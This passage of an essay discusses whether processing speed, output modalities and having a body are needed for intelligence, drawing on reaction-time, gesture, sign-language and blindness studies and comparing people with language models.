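Psychologists can learn little about differences in ability from rates of output, so they usually study simpler kinds of speed. In a reaction-time test, people press a button as soon as they see a signal. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviews 172 studies from fifty years of research, with 53,542 participants in total. People with higher intelligence scores tended to be faster, but the average correlations were modest.

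Inspection time tends to correlate more strongly with test scores. In the usual version, two lines of different length flash up before a pattern covers them, and the person says which line was longer. The researcher shortens the flash until the person starts making mistakes. People can take as long as they like to answer, so the test measures how quickly they take something in rather than how quickly they move.

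In a study of 1,176 adults by Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, scores on two tests of processing speed correlated 0.43 and 0.25 with the g factor, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.25 is modest. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the quicker of two people picked at random will also have the higher g score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

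Even a strong correlation between speed and intelligence would not show what causes it. Thinking quickly might help people reason, because they can combine two facts before they forget the first. But reasoning well could also make people faster, since someone who spots a good strategy finishes sooner. Many intelligence tests also have time limits, so some of the correlation arises because the scores already reward speed.

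A third factor, such as the general condition of the brain, might instead affect both speed and ability. Schirner and colleagues cite research in which reaction time predicted death better than high blood pressure or obesity did, and was second only to smoking. Slow reactions are more likely a sign of poor health than the cause of so many deaths, and poor health could also lower test scores. Schirner and colleagues also report that people who train their processing speed don't improve on tasks they haven't practised, which counts against the idea that speed makes people intelligent.

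### Speeding people up with nicotine

The direct way to find out whether speed causes ability is to make people faster and test them again. Nicotine is one way to do this. Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed*, found that people had shorter inspection times after smoking a cigarette with nicotine than after pretending to smoke or not smoking.

In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested whether nicotine given through the skin raised people's intelligence scores as well as their speed. Their conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports that 47 people were each tested with nicotine and with a placebo, and that neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers measured speed with a task in which people memorise a short list and then decide whether a new item was on it.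 They also recorded the P3, an electrical brain response that typically peaks about a third of a second after a person sees something important.

| Measure | Share of variation linked to nicotine (ω²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| Delay of the P3 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Intelligence test score | 0.05 | 0.078 |

Nicotine made people react faster and made the P3 occur earlier. The difference in test scores was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence, and that some structural property of the brain probably affects both.

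The results support a weaker conclusion, that it is uncertain whether nicotine affects the scores. A p-value of 0.078 means that if nicotine had no effect on the scores, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 8% of such experiments. That is too often to be confident of an effect, but it is not evidence that there is none. The estimated effect on the scores was not much smaller than the one on reaction times, and with 47 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

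The experiment also tested only a brief change in adults' speed. Someone who has been slightly quicker since childhood may have learned more from every lesson, and a nicotine patch can't reproduce that. But the experiment does make it unlikely that a small, temporary gain in speed produces a large, immediate gain in reasoning.

### Slower on hard questions

More able people are sometimes slower. Schirner and colleagues examined how long 1,176 people took to solve 24 visual puzzles, which got harder as the test went on and had no time limit. Each puzzle required finding the rules behind a pattern. People who solved more puzzles tended to spend longer on the ones they got right, with a correlation of 0.72.

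This result could have been misleading, because the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row. The best solvers got further, so they faced more of the hard questions that took longer. The researchers therefore compared people on one question at a time. People with higher scores answered the first eight questions correctly in less time than others did, but took more time on the remaining sixteen.

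Hard puzzles consist of smaller ones, and a person who settles on an answer before solving those will often be wrong. Schirner and colleagues studied how this might work by building computer models of 650 participants' brains. When activity in different regions was less synchronised, the simulated decision circuits settled on answers too early. More synchrony slowed them but let them gather more evidence and hold it in memory for longer, and they made fewer mistakes.

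Guessing may explain part of the pattern. The researchers timed only correct answers, and on a hard multiple-choice question, lucky guesses, which tend to be quick, will make up a larger share of correct answers among weaker solvers than among stronger ones. Patience might matter too, since people who care about doing well may persist longer and solve more. Neither possibility would make speed a better guide to ability, because a quick response to a hard question could come from someone who sees the solution at once or from someone who has given up.

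### More computation before the answer

Researchers can stop a machine early or let it run on, then compare its answers, which is hard to do with people. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* describes a test of this kind on small neural networks that had learned either simple or complex ways of choosing a combination of items. The researchers stopped the networks at various points and forced them to answer. Networks using the complex method took longer to reach their target performance than those using the simple one, and considered more combinations on the way. Animals working on the same kind of problem also deliberated for longer when their solutions took more steps.

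A language model runs once per token, so writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning gives it 2,000 more runs before it begins its answer. This extra computation doesn't have to produce words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that, on several tasks, models that reason in images or in internal numerical states do better than models that reason in words. Such a model may do a lot of computation while producing no visible output.

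GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup, which suggests that a system's ability to build on its earlier reasoning also matters.

Extra computation doesn't always help, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its developers let it try each question many times and take the majority answer. If the attempts are independent, the result depends on how good a single attempt is:

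| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 25 attempts | Majority of 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 15% | 2% |

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, so it lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is wrong. One model's attempts are not independent, because they come from the same training and often repeat the same errors, so both the gains and the losses are smaller in practice than in the table.

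A longer chain of reasoning has a similar weakness. If each step carries a 1% risk of a mistake that the model never corrects, a chain of 50 steps has about a 61% chance of containing no such mistakes, and a chain of 200 steps has about a 13% chance. Longer reasoning helps when the model uses the additional steps to check its work or try another approach, but not when they only add chances for error.

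Extra attempts help most when something can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. A proof-checking program can then pick out the correct proof. No such program exists for deciding whether a poem is good or a marriage is worth saving, so a model that makes 500 attempts at those questions may have no way to choose among its answers.

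### What a fast answer shows

Timing the teacher and the language model therefore shows very little about which of them reasons better. Among people, quick correct answers are a weak sign of higher ability on easy questions and of lower ability on hard ones. These correlations cannot be applied to machines, because they describe differences between people, whose brains work in much the same way. A model's speed depends on its hardware and on how much reasoning its developers allow, so two models that respond in the same time may have done very different amounts of computation.

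Speed can still be good evidence when the observer knows how long each step takes the thinker. A child asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 who answers 5,050 within a few seconds has almost certainly not added them one by one. She has probably noticed that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, such as 1 and 100 or 2 and 99. A computer that gives the same answer in a thousandth of a second may have done all 99 additions.

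## Whether the form and variety of output matter

A teacher explaining why there are infinitely many primes speaks, draws, points and changes her tone, often all at once, while a language model returns only text. According to the expression argument, this is a difference in kind, but the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that the form of an answer is part of the intelligence that produced it.

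### Many forms and many problems

A system can be broad in the forms of output it produces, such as text, speech, images and movement, or in the problems it solves. A media player is broad only in the first way. It can play a lecture in any language, a film or a symphony, and it can move the keys of a connected player piano, but it can't answer questions about what it plays. A mathematician who communicates only in writing gives up nearly all her forms of output, but she can still prove the same theorems, plan a journey and advise a friend.

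If she gave up drawing even in private, she might find it harder to come up with proofs, because a sketch can help her think through a proof as well as explain it. But it would help her think just as much if she never showed it to anyone.

Pothos and Widdows argue that schools, particularly in English-speaking countries, have preferred written demonstrations of intelligence, and that this preference has affected how people view and pursue AI. They observe that by the 1600s teachers counted Leibniz's calculus, but not his mine pumps, as part of his scientific work. This is a good reason to distrust a test that accepts only written answers, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs several forms of output. A mechanic who cannot write, and who shows what she knows only by repairing engines, is no less intelligent for having a single form of output.

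### One channel for everything

One can also argue generally that the number of forms of output doesn't limit what a system can express. Any finite output can be encoded as a string of bits, so one channel that carries bits can carry everything that many channels carry.

A digital image can be conveyed as typed numbers. It is a grid of coloured points, or pixels, and a computer usually stores each pixel as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. With 8 bits for each number, a pixel takes 24 bits, so an uncompressed image of 1024 by 1024 pixels contains about 25.2 million bits (1024 × 1024 × 24). Someone who knew the value of every pixel could type them all out, and a reader with paints could use them to recreate the picture.

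| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send the image |
|---|---|---|
| A person typing at the rate Zheng and Meister estimate | 10 | 29 days |
| A language model writing 1,000 tokens of ordinary English per second | about 4,000 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| A home internet connection | 100 million | a quarter of a second |

Sound and movement can be encoded as bits in the same way. A minute of stereo music on a compact disc takes about 85 million bits. To record the teacher's arm during her three-minute explanation, a researcher might measure seven joint angles a hundred times a second and store each measurement in 16 bits. The recording would take about 2 million bits, equivalent to a little over two days of typing. Real movements are continuous, so the numbers only approximate them, but a fine enough measurement loses nothing that a viewer could notice.

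Most pictures that people want to send also have patterns that allow a much shorter description. "A red disc in the middle of a white square" takes a few seconds to type, and a drawing program can turn it into all 25.2 million bits of the picture. The same things can therefore be said through any channel, though some channels are slower or less convenient.

After a stroke in 1995, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could move almost nothing except his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. His case shows that people can keep their intelligence with hardly any means of expression, but not that they could acquire it that way, because he had spoken and moved normally for more than forty years before the stroke.

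The argument has two limits. First, it covers descriptions of actions, not the actions themselves. A file that records every movement of a surgeon's hands does not close a wound until something with hands carries out those movements. Second, a channel may be able to carry more than the thinker can put into it. Most people would recognise a close friend but couldn't write down the colour of a single pixel in a photograph of her face. An examiner who sees only written answers may therefore underestimate what someone knows, and could learn more by letting them point to the right photograph.

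### Live conversation

The best objection to the encoding argument is that the effect of signals in live conversation depends partly on their timing and how they overlap. A smile that takes a month to arrive, for example, doesn't have the effect of an immediate one. A string of bits that arrives later or in sequence might therefore preserve every detail of the signals and still fail to have the same effect.

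*Multimodal Language Processing in Human Communication* (Holler and Levinson, 2019) reports that the average gap between speakers' turns in conversation is around 0 to 200 milliseconds. Preparing to speak takes more than 500 milliseconds, so people must start planning a reply before the other person has finished. Listeners may take a long gap as reluctance to agree.

The signals within a turn don't all start at the same time either. Lip movements can begin 100 to 300 milliseconds before the matching sound, and a gesture can precede the word it goes with by anything from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. The listener has to pair each gesture with the right words and ignore movements that mean nothing, such as scratching an arm. Despite this extra work, people reply faster to questions that come with a hand or head gesture than to those without one. Holler and Levinson suggest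 that the early signals help listeners predict what is coming. For example, a listener who sees raised eyebrows and an open palm would expect a question, and therefore a word such as "who" or "what".

*The multimodal facilitation effect in human communication* (Drijvers and Holler, 2022) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants listened to recorded conversations and repeated the words aloud as quickly as they could. They were faster when they could also see the speakers, and the more they could see, the fewer mistakes they made. The result makes it unlikely that the extra visual signals are mainly a burden, although repeating words is not the same as understanding them.

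Bodily signals also add meanings that words leave out. *Visual bodily signals as core devices for coordinating minds in interaction* (Holler, 2022) gives many examples. A speaker who rolls their eyes may mean a remark ironically, and one who looks away may be about to decline an offer. People make smaller or less precise gestures for things their listener already knows about. If one person mimes a man carrying a big grocery bag, the other may repeat the mime later to show they remember which man it was.

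A transcript of the words alone would lose pauses and facial expressions, but a longer text can describe them. A novelist can write that a character rolled her eyes, and a researcher can record the length of every pause. However, text cannot make the reader wait through the pause after a marriage proposal, or let a speaker see the listener frown and rephrase the sentence halfway through. These effects depend on both people responding to each other as they talk.

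Some problems therefore need live expression, just as some need speed. Examples include comforting a frightened child and teaching a student who is too shy to say that she is lost. Bodily expression helps solve such problems, and sometimes nothing else works as well. It is also evidence of what someone thinks, since a frown or a delay can reveal it before they speak.

Holler goes further and holds that the human communication system is a combination of speech and visible signals, rather than spoken language alone. If she is right, expression is an essential part of human face-to-face communication. That still wouldn't make it part of intelligence, because people reason well by letter and over the telephone.

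### Gesture and the speaker's own thinking

Gestures may also help the person who makes them. In *Explaining Math*, the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues asked adults and children to solve a mathematics problem and then explain their solution while remembering a list of letters or words. They sometimes allowed people to gesture and sometimes told them to keep their hands on the table, according to a review of the experiment in *Integrating Embodied Cognition and Information Processing*. Both adults and children remembered significantly more of the list when they gestured. The researchers conclude that gesturing reduces the mental effort of explaining, which leaves more for remembering the list.

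The measured benefit of gesturing was in memory, not mathematics. People who kept their hands still could also explain their solutions, but doing so apparently took up more of their memory. We would expect this if gesture is an aid to thinking, and other aids might free up memory in the same way. Jotting down a few figures, for example, also leaves less to hold in mind.

*Gesturing Gives Children New Ideas About Math* reports that gesturing affected how much children learned from a mathematics lesson. Some children had to make gestures that matched a correct way of solving the problem, others had to make partly correct gestures, and the rest had to make none. The first group learned most and the last group least. Since the first two groups both moved their hands, what the gestures represented made a difference, which suggests that the children got information from their own hands. Gesture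 is therefore enabling in a stronger sense than saving effort, but the children could presumably have got the same information from a diagram or a well-chosen sentence.

People can gesture without ever having seen anyone do it. Iverson and Goldin-Meadow (1998) filmed 12 children and teenagers who had been blind from birth as they answered reasoning questions, along with 12 sighted ones of similar ages. All the blind speakers gestured, at about the same rate as the sighted speakers. To describe someone pouring a liquid, for example, speakers in both groups curved a hand into a C and tilted it. The researchers then gave the same tasks to four younger blind children, who gestured even though they had been told that the experimenter was blind too.

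The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference in how often people gestured. But all 16 blind speakers gestured, and even one would have been enough to show that people don't need to learn to gesture by watching others. Iverson and Goldin-Meadow conclude that gesture is integral to speaking, but leave open whether it only reflects the speaker's thinking or also helps it.

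A later experiment with adults found that people's gestures depend more on the language they speak than on what they have seen. *Is Seeing Gesture Necessary to Gesture Like a Native Speaker?* compared 40 people blind from birth, half of them native speakers of English and half of Turkish, with 80 sighted speakers of the same languages, half of whom wore blindfolds. English and Turkish speakers gesture differently when they describe movement. According to UChicago News, the blind speakers' gestures resembled those of sighted speakers of the same language.

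These experiments concern how people speak, and gesture can be integral to human speech without being part of intelligence. Similarly, sweating is part of how humans run, but a wheeled robot can cover the same ground without it. For an observer, gesture is useful mainly as evidence of thought. Blind speakers have not copied their gestures from anyone, so the tilted hand is a fairly direct sign of how the speaker is thinking about the liquid.

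### Sign languages

Sign languages allow a cleaner test of whether the form matters, since they replace the voice entirely. Bellugi and Fischer (1972), in *A comparison of sign language and spoken language*, found that a sign in American Sign Language takes longer to produce than a spoken English word, but that a proposition, or complete statement, takes about the same time in either language. According to British Deaf News, people who had deaf parents and were fluent in both languages told the same stories in each, averaging 4.7 words or 2.3 signs per second.

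A single sign can express as much as two words partly because signers use space and several parts of the body at once. In American Sign Language, the direction the hand moves in the sign for "give" can show who gives and who receives, while the eyebrows mark the sentence as a question. An English speaker needs separate words for the giver and the receiver.

Later research is consistent with this. *Professional or Amateur?* cites simultaneous interpreters' everyday work as evidence that spoken and signed languages convey similar amounts of meaning per second, since interpreters could not otherwise keep up. *Constructing Complexity in a Young Sign Language* compares older and younger users of a sign language that is still developing. The younger ones signed faster and packed more signs into each phrase, but everyone produced roughly 100 phrases in two minutes. The researchers infer that people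 form and express units of thought at the same rate however complex their language is. Phrase counts are limited evidence for this, because the inference assumes that each phrase expresses one unit of thought.

Sign language is different from the gestures that hearing people make as they talk. In 2025, *Signers and Speakers Show Distinct Temporal Kinematic Signatures* reported that signing, like speech, is compressed in time, as one would expect of a system that carries a lot of information. Gestures that accompany speech are not a complete language, so there is no reason to expect the same compression in them. A fluent signer could convey all of a proof, but most hearing people could convey very little of it by gesture alone.

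The voice is therefore not part of intelligence, and other means of expression can replace it. A proof in sign language is as good evidence of intelligence as the same proof in speech, though only to someone who understands it. But signers use their hands, faces and bodies, so sign languages can't show that intelligence doesn't need bodily expression of some kind. The evidence for that comes from writing and from cases such as Bauby's.

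### The Total Turing Test

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thinks text isn't enough to show whether a machine has a mind, even if people can express any answer in it. He argues that the usual Turing test only requires a machine to be a convincing pen pal, whereas people can also recognise, handle and describe the things around them. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) therefore proposes a Total Turing Test. To pass, a robot must do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, and people must be unable to tell its behaviour from a real person's. It need not look human, since Harnad thinks audiences used to the robots of *Star Wars* will not count a metal exterior against it.

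Harnad later made this one step in a series. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, the lowest step is a "toy" that imitates a fragment of human ability. Next come the pen pal and the robot, followed by a machine that also matches people in its internal workings.

Harnad has several reasons for preferring the robot to the pen pal:

- People judge that others have minds from everything they do, not only from what they write.
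- Many different mechanisms could imitate one human ability, but far fewer could imitate all of them. He compares a model of a single ability to a law of motion that covers only some movements of some objects.
- He doubts that a machine could talk sensibly about objects for long if it had never dealt with any. In evolution, many species could move and perceive without having language, but none that he knows of had language without those abilities.
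- The robot escapes Searle's Chinese room. Searle can do everything a symbol-handling program does and still not understand Chinese. But to do everything a seeing robot does, he would have to act as its light sensors too, by looking at the objects himself, and then he really would see them.

If Searle has to see to imitate the robot, then seeing involves more than handling symbols. But it doesn't follow that a system that can't see fails to understand what it reads, any more than it follows for a blind person.

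Harnad expected critics to mention blind people. He answered that researchers should model the normal case before studying exceptions, and he doubted that a body could lose all its senses and still have a mind. This is reasonable advice for engineers, but the philosopher Larry Hauser's detailed reply describes problems with using it as a standard for having a mind.

Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, objects that if passing the test is necessary for having a mind, no animal has one, and the test threatens to exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed as well. He doubts that there is a normal case. Most sighted people hear poorly compared with many blind people, all people have a poor sense of smell compared with dogs, and no one person can do most of the things that human beings can do. Hauser adds that in everyday life we credit creatures with particular mental abilities because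 of particular things they do. For example, we say that a dog wants to go out because it scratches at the door, without first testing its other abilities.

He also poses a dilemma for Harnad, who suspects that using language well requires the abilities of a robot. If it does, a machine that passes the written test must already have those abilities, and the robot test adds nothing. If it doesn't, a machine might understand language perfectly and still fail the robot test, which would then be the wrong test of understanding.

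Harnad could reply to the first half that a written test is always limited in practice. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had five minutes, and a machine might pass in that time without abilities it would need in a longer conversation. Asking a robot to fetch the blue cup from behind the kettle could reveal the missing abilities sooner. This is a fair defence of the robot test as a source of evidence, but it gives no reason to fail a machine that shows its understanding in other ways. Researchers can also make a written test harder to fake by lengthening it and adding unfamiliar games or unsolved problems.

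Harnad's doubt that a machine could keep up a conversation without a robotic body now looks too strong, since language models trained only on text have discussed the physical world coherently and at length. Whether their words mean anything to them is a separate dispute about grounding.

*Peeking Behind the Screen*, by the psychologist Robert French, argues against the Total Turing Test on the grounds that the ordinary typed test is already too hard. French argues that a rigorous interrogator could expose anything that had not lived a human life in a body almost identical to ours. He compares the typed test to testing people's strength by asking them to lift a rock that weighs 25 tonnes. Anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong, but nobody will, so the test can't distinguish strong people from weak ones. If French is right, a human body matters to the typed test because the test detects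 human experience, so a Martian scientist would fail it too.

Harnad didn't think that even the robot test proved that a candidate has a mind, because he equated having a mind with having experiences, which only the candidate can observe. Hauser finds it odd to recommend a test as scientifically better while denying that passing it is any evidence of a mind. On either view, the ability to move and handle things is at most a sign of intelligence in the test, and a candidate without it may still be intelligent.

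### What machines produce in 2026

The expression argument's first premise, that machines don't express themselves in several modalities at once, is out of date. Developers now offer models that generate text, code, speech, music, images and video. Some models also operate computers or send movement commands to robots. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, could produce text, speech and images natively, meaning that it generated them itself instead of writing instructions for another program.

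One common method of generating images applies the encoding argument. A small network learns a numbered list of image fragments, so that any picture can be approximated by a sequence of numbers from the list. The main model then predicts those numbers one after another, as it predicts words, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. If the 1024 by 1024 image is divided into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and each square becomes one of 16,384 possible fragments, the image takes 4,096 tokens of 14 bits each, or about 57,000 bits instead of 25.2 million. At 1,000 tokens per second, that takes about four seconds, while the same model would need 1 hour 45 minutes to send every pixel as text. However, fine details may change when the decoder rebuilds the picture. Many other image models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture.

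Some of this output is in forms that people can't produce unaided. A person can picture a landscape but needs a hand and a brush or pencil to show it to anyone, and no singer can sound like a whole orchestra. Models can also summarise the meaning of a paragraph as a list of a thousand or more numbers, which other programs use to find similar paragraphs among millions. But Holler and Levinson include handshakes and embraces in human communication, and a chatbot on a screen can offer neither. If we measured intelligence by variety of output, the ranking of people and machines would depend on how we divided the forms and which ones we counted.

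Whether a new form of output makes a system more general depends on what else the system gains with it. If a developer connects a text-only model to a program that reads text aloud, the system becomes useful to people who are driving or can't read, but its answers contain the same insights and mistakes as before. A model that generates speech directly may gain a little more, since it can learn when a hesitant or joking tone suits what it is saying.

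Images can make a bigger difference. A model could be asked to draw how a sheet of paper would look after being folded twice, punched through with a hole and unfolded. If the model reliably draws the right number of holes in the right places, it can solve a kind of spatial problem. A list of the holes' positions would show the same ability, but a beautiful drawing with the holes in the wrong places would not. If training on pictures taught the model to solve such problems, that training made it more general, and it would remain so even if its developers later limited it to answering in words.

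The case is less clear when the new ability belongs to an attached tool. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, but they admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Testing the whole system is right for a practical question, such as whether it can design and illustrate a textbook. But if the question is how intelligent the model itself is, a drawing program that carries out its instructions is more like a brush, so the model gets credit for choosing what to draw but not for the neat lines the program produces.

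## Whether intelligence needs a body and senses

Connecting a language model to a voice or a drawing program changes how it delivers its answers. Many critics think that it lacks something more basic, a body that has dealt with the things its words describe. They may have any of three claims in mind:

- A thinker needs a body for as long as it thinks.
- A thinker needs a body while its mind develops, but may manage without one afterwards.
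- A thinker needs some contact with a world outside it, which might come through a cable instead of a body.

Each claim needs different evidence. If an adult loses all movement and can still think, that is evidence against the claim that intelligence needs a moving body throughout life, but not against the claim that it needs one in childhood. A machine that learned to reason without ever having a body would be evidence against both claims, although it might still have had contact with the world through text that people wrote.

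### Why a body might matter

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that people are intelligent because they live in the world with a body, not because they follow rules. In *Intelligence Socialism*, Pavese repeats Dreyfus's story of a chess grandmaster who, when very short of time, sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position. Dreyfus thought that chess and driving both depend on a trained bodily sensitivity that adapts to each situation. The story suggests that experts can act well without consulting rules. But people can play blindfold chess without touching a piece, and a neural network can pick a strong move without a body or a list of rules to consult.

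The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view by building machines that reacted directly to their sensors, with no detailed internal model of their surroundings. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that life took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, but people invented writing only about five thousand years ago. He inferred that moving and perceiving are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both. Ma and Narayanan (2026) write in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that Brooks regarded perception and action as the only necessary components of intelligence. But the fact that one ability evolved before another doesn't show that the later one requires the earlier. AI systems have proved long-open conjectures even though they still control bodies less reliably than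 people do, so engineers evidently did not have to solve movement first.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, proposes that a body is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, and that having one may turn the "simulated" general intelligence of language models into the actual kind. Its main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. It also argues that a body would help an agent learn, because an agent that explores and changes its surroundings finds out what its actions lead to, and the results give it meaningful rewards and punishments to learn from.

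The agreed examples are also all made of living cells, so we can't tell from them alone which of their common features are necessary. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) describes human intelligence as a sample of one and tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people happen to have. The explanation of how a body helps is more persuasive, but it supports only the claim that a body enables intelligence, and other sources of feedback might do the same.

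Fellous and colleagues also use "body" more broadly than most people do. They count a simulated system as embodied if it senses its surroundings, acts on them under physical constraints and keeps its identity over time, so a character in a physics simulation could qualify. One workshop participant, Christopher Kanan, thinks language models will never become human-like, but predicts other AI systems will by the mid-2030s, with some form of body to ground them. If they are right, machines need bodies, which engineers can supply.

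### Joining modalities together

Developers have tried to make language models more general by adding images, sound and robot movements. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science, argues that this can't replace interaction with the world. In a typical multimodal model, an encoder turns each kind of input into a list of numbers in a shared space, and separate decoders turn these lists into text, pictures or movements. Spiegel objects that the lists leave out much of what a concept involves, so each decoder has to fill in the details, and the details may not agree. He also objects that the model learns concepts people have already formed, when it should learn to form new ones from experience.

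Spiegel also argues that language models lack a physical understanding of the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and could then read the board position from its internal states. Some took this as a sign that language models also form models of the world. Spiegel replies that a list of moves fully determines an Othello position, but no description fully determines the state of the physical world. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done with pen and paper.

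He suspects that language models have learned rules about words instead. A system could avoid the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" without knowing anything about fridges. It would only need to put "the fridge" and "the apple" in different grammatical categories and have a rule about which can be inside the other.

A system that did this for every ordered pair of 10,000 nouns would need nearly 100 million rules, whereas it would need to learn only 10,000 approximate sizes. Sorting the nouns into classes would shorten the list of rules, but classes based on what fits inside what would already contain much knowledge about size. Still, a network does not always learn the simpler solution. Spiegel mentions that the Othello network relied partly on rules that are false in some games, such as treating a square as empty if it had not been played before a certain other move.

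Sweeping is a weaker example than it looks. It takes a body, but it also takes a broom, and we don't think people become less intelligent when they put the broom down. The intelligence is in choosing the movements, which a robot's computer does by turning numbers from a camera into numbers for the motors. Spiegel is probably right that people can't put everything they know about sweeping into words, but that is a reason to train machines on more than words, as he recommends. He wants a single system to process text, images and video, and a single system to write, handle objects and move around.

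### Skilled movement as a form of intelligence

Pavese argues that bodily skill displays intelligence, just as skill at mathematics does. On her account, behaviour is intelligent if it serves a goal, adapts to new circumstances and improves with experience, and skilled movement does all three. For example, researchers found that cigar rollers were still getting faster after seven years and more than ten million cigars.

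Her best example is the American high jumper Dick Fosbury. In high school he failed to clear the minimum height for competitions with the usual technique, in which the jumper faces the bar. He worked out that he could lift his legs clear more easily if he went over backwards, and then spent years refining the jump and the run-up. He won the Olympic gold medal in 1968, and his technique transformed the sport.

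Pothos and Widdows say that we wouldn't call someone intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle, since nearly everyone can. Pavese can agree about walking, because her claim covers only expertise that takes long practice. A harder objection is that Fosbury did much of his thinking between jumps. Pavese replies that experts also have to think during a performance, because no one can plan for every opponent, surface and change in the weather.

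If Pavese is right, being bodily is not a good reason for psychologists to leave motor skills out of their test batteries. But she argues only that bodily skill is intelligent, not that intelligence requires it, and she counts chess as a skill that people can exercise entirely in their heads. A robot could also meet her three conditions, as Fosbury did, by inventing a better way to jump and adjusting it after each failure.

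### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues reject the need for a body in a paragraph that Daily Nous quotes. They write that people would call "a disembodied alien communicating by radio" intelligent, and also a brain kept alive in a vat. Their third example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They conclude that general intelligence can exist without the ability to move. Johnson cites another of their examples, the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. No human can do this, but nobody thinks human intelligence is less general for that reason.

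Will Conner objects that Hawking did have a body, and that he pursued his own goals with the help of technology. Hawking had also learned to walk, talk and handle objects as a child, and was 21 when doctors diagnosed the disease that gradually paralysed him. He could still see, hear and feel after he lost movement. His case is strong evidence that an adult can keep a brilliant mind with very little movement, but it doesn't show that a child who could barely move would develop one.

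The brain-in-a-vat example has a similar weakness. Most people who imagine it probably picture an adult's brain, with memories of life in a body. We would be much less confident that a brain was intelligent if it had grown in the vat and never received a signal from outside.

If we would call the alien intelligent before finding out whether it had a body, then having a body is not part of what we mean by "intelligent". Intelligence may still require a body without our knowing it yet. People called a liquid water long before anyone knew that it had to contain hydrogen, and it might likewise turn out that only creatures with bodies can send such messages. The alien's lack of a body is an assumption, so the example can't settle whether such an alien is possible.

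Conner thinks Chen and colleagues have also misunderstood their opponents. Many people consider some molluscs intelligent, he says, so they can hardly believe that intelligence requires a human body. In his view, the serious claim is that general intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it. That requirement excludes much less than requiring a body would. An alien talking to us by radio gets feedback from our replies, and an AI agent that writes software gets it from error messages.

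Daniel Story's objection to the definition also applies here. An alien that couldn't control a body might be intelligent, but it wouldn't count as generally intelligent under a definition based on human tasks. Chen and colleagues could answer that human tasks are just a convenient sample of the problems a general intelligence might solve. The alien could then make up for the missing motor tasks by solving other kinds of problem. But the definition would lose its simplicity, because they would have to say how much variety is enough.

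Tim Maudlin thinks a machine's origin affects how much its answers prove, and he adds that AI systems did not grow up or go to school. But a childhood is only one sign of how someone came to give good answers.

### People who have never seen or walked

Studies of people who have lacked a sense or an ability to move since birth are better evidence about development than Hawking's case. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

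Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour, but they didn't. The researchers concluded that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from other things they know, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

Blind people can also understand how colour works without knowing the colours of many things. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They gave similar explanations: natural things of one kind tend to look alike, stop signs have to be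 recognisable, and cars can be any colour their owners like.

Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if understanding language as people do depends on bodily experience, then models trained only on text can't understand it that way. The studies of blind participants show that people can learn a great deal about the visible world without vision, through their other senses and language. They don't show that language could replace all the senses, because the participants had touched cats and heard dogs.

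Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, provides similar evidence about movement. Many children who have it never walk. In *Intelligence and Cognitive Function in Children and Adolescents with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (2002), Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 patients aged 6 to 18. Their average intelligence score was 109.6, compared with 107.3 for 45 of their healthy siblings and 104.1 for 59 other healthy children. The patients were not behind, although some had the mildest form of the disease and people with that form can often walk.

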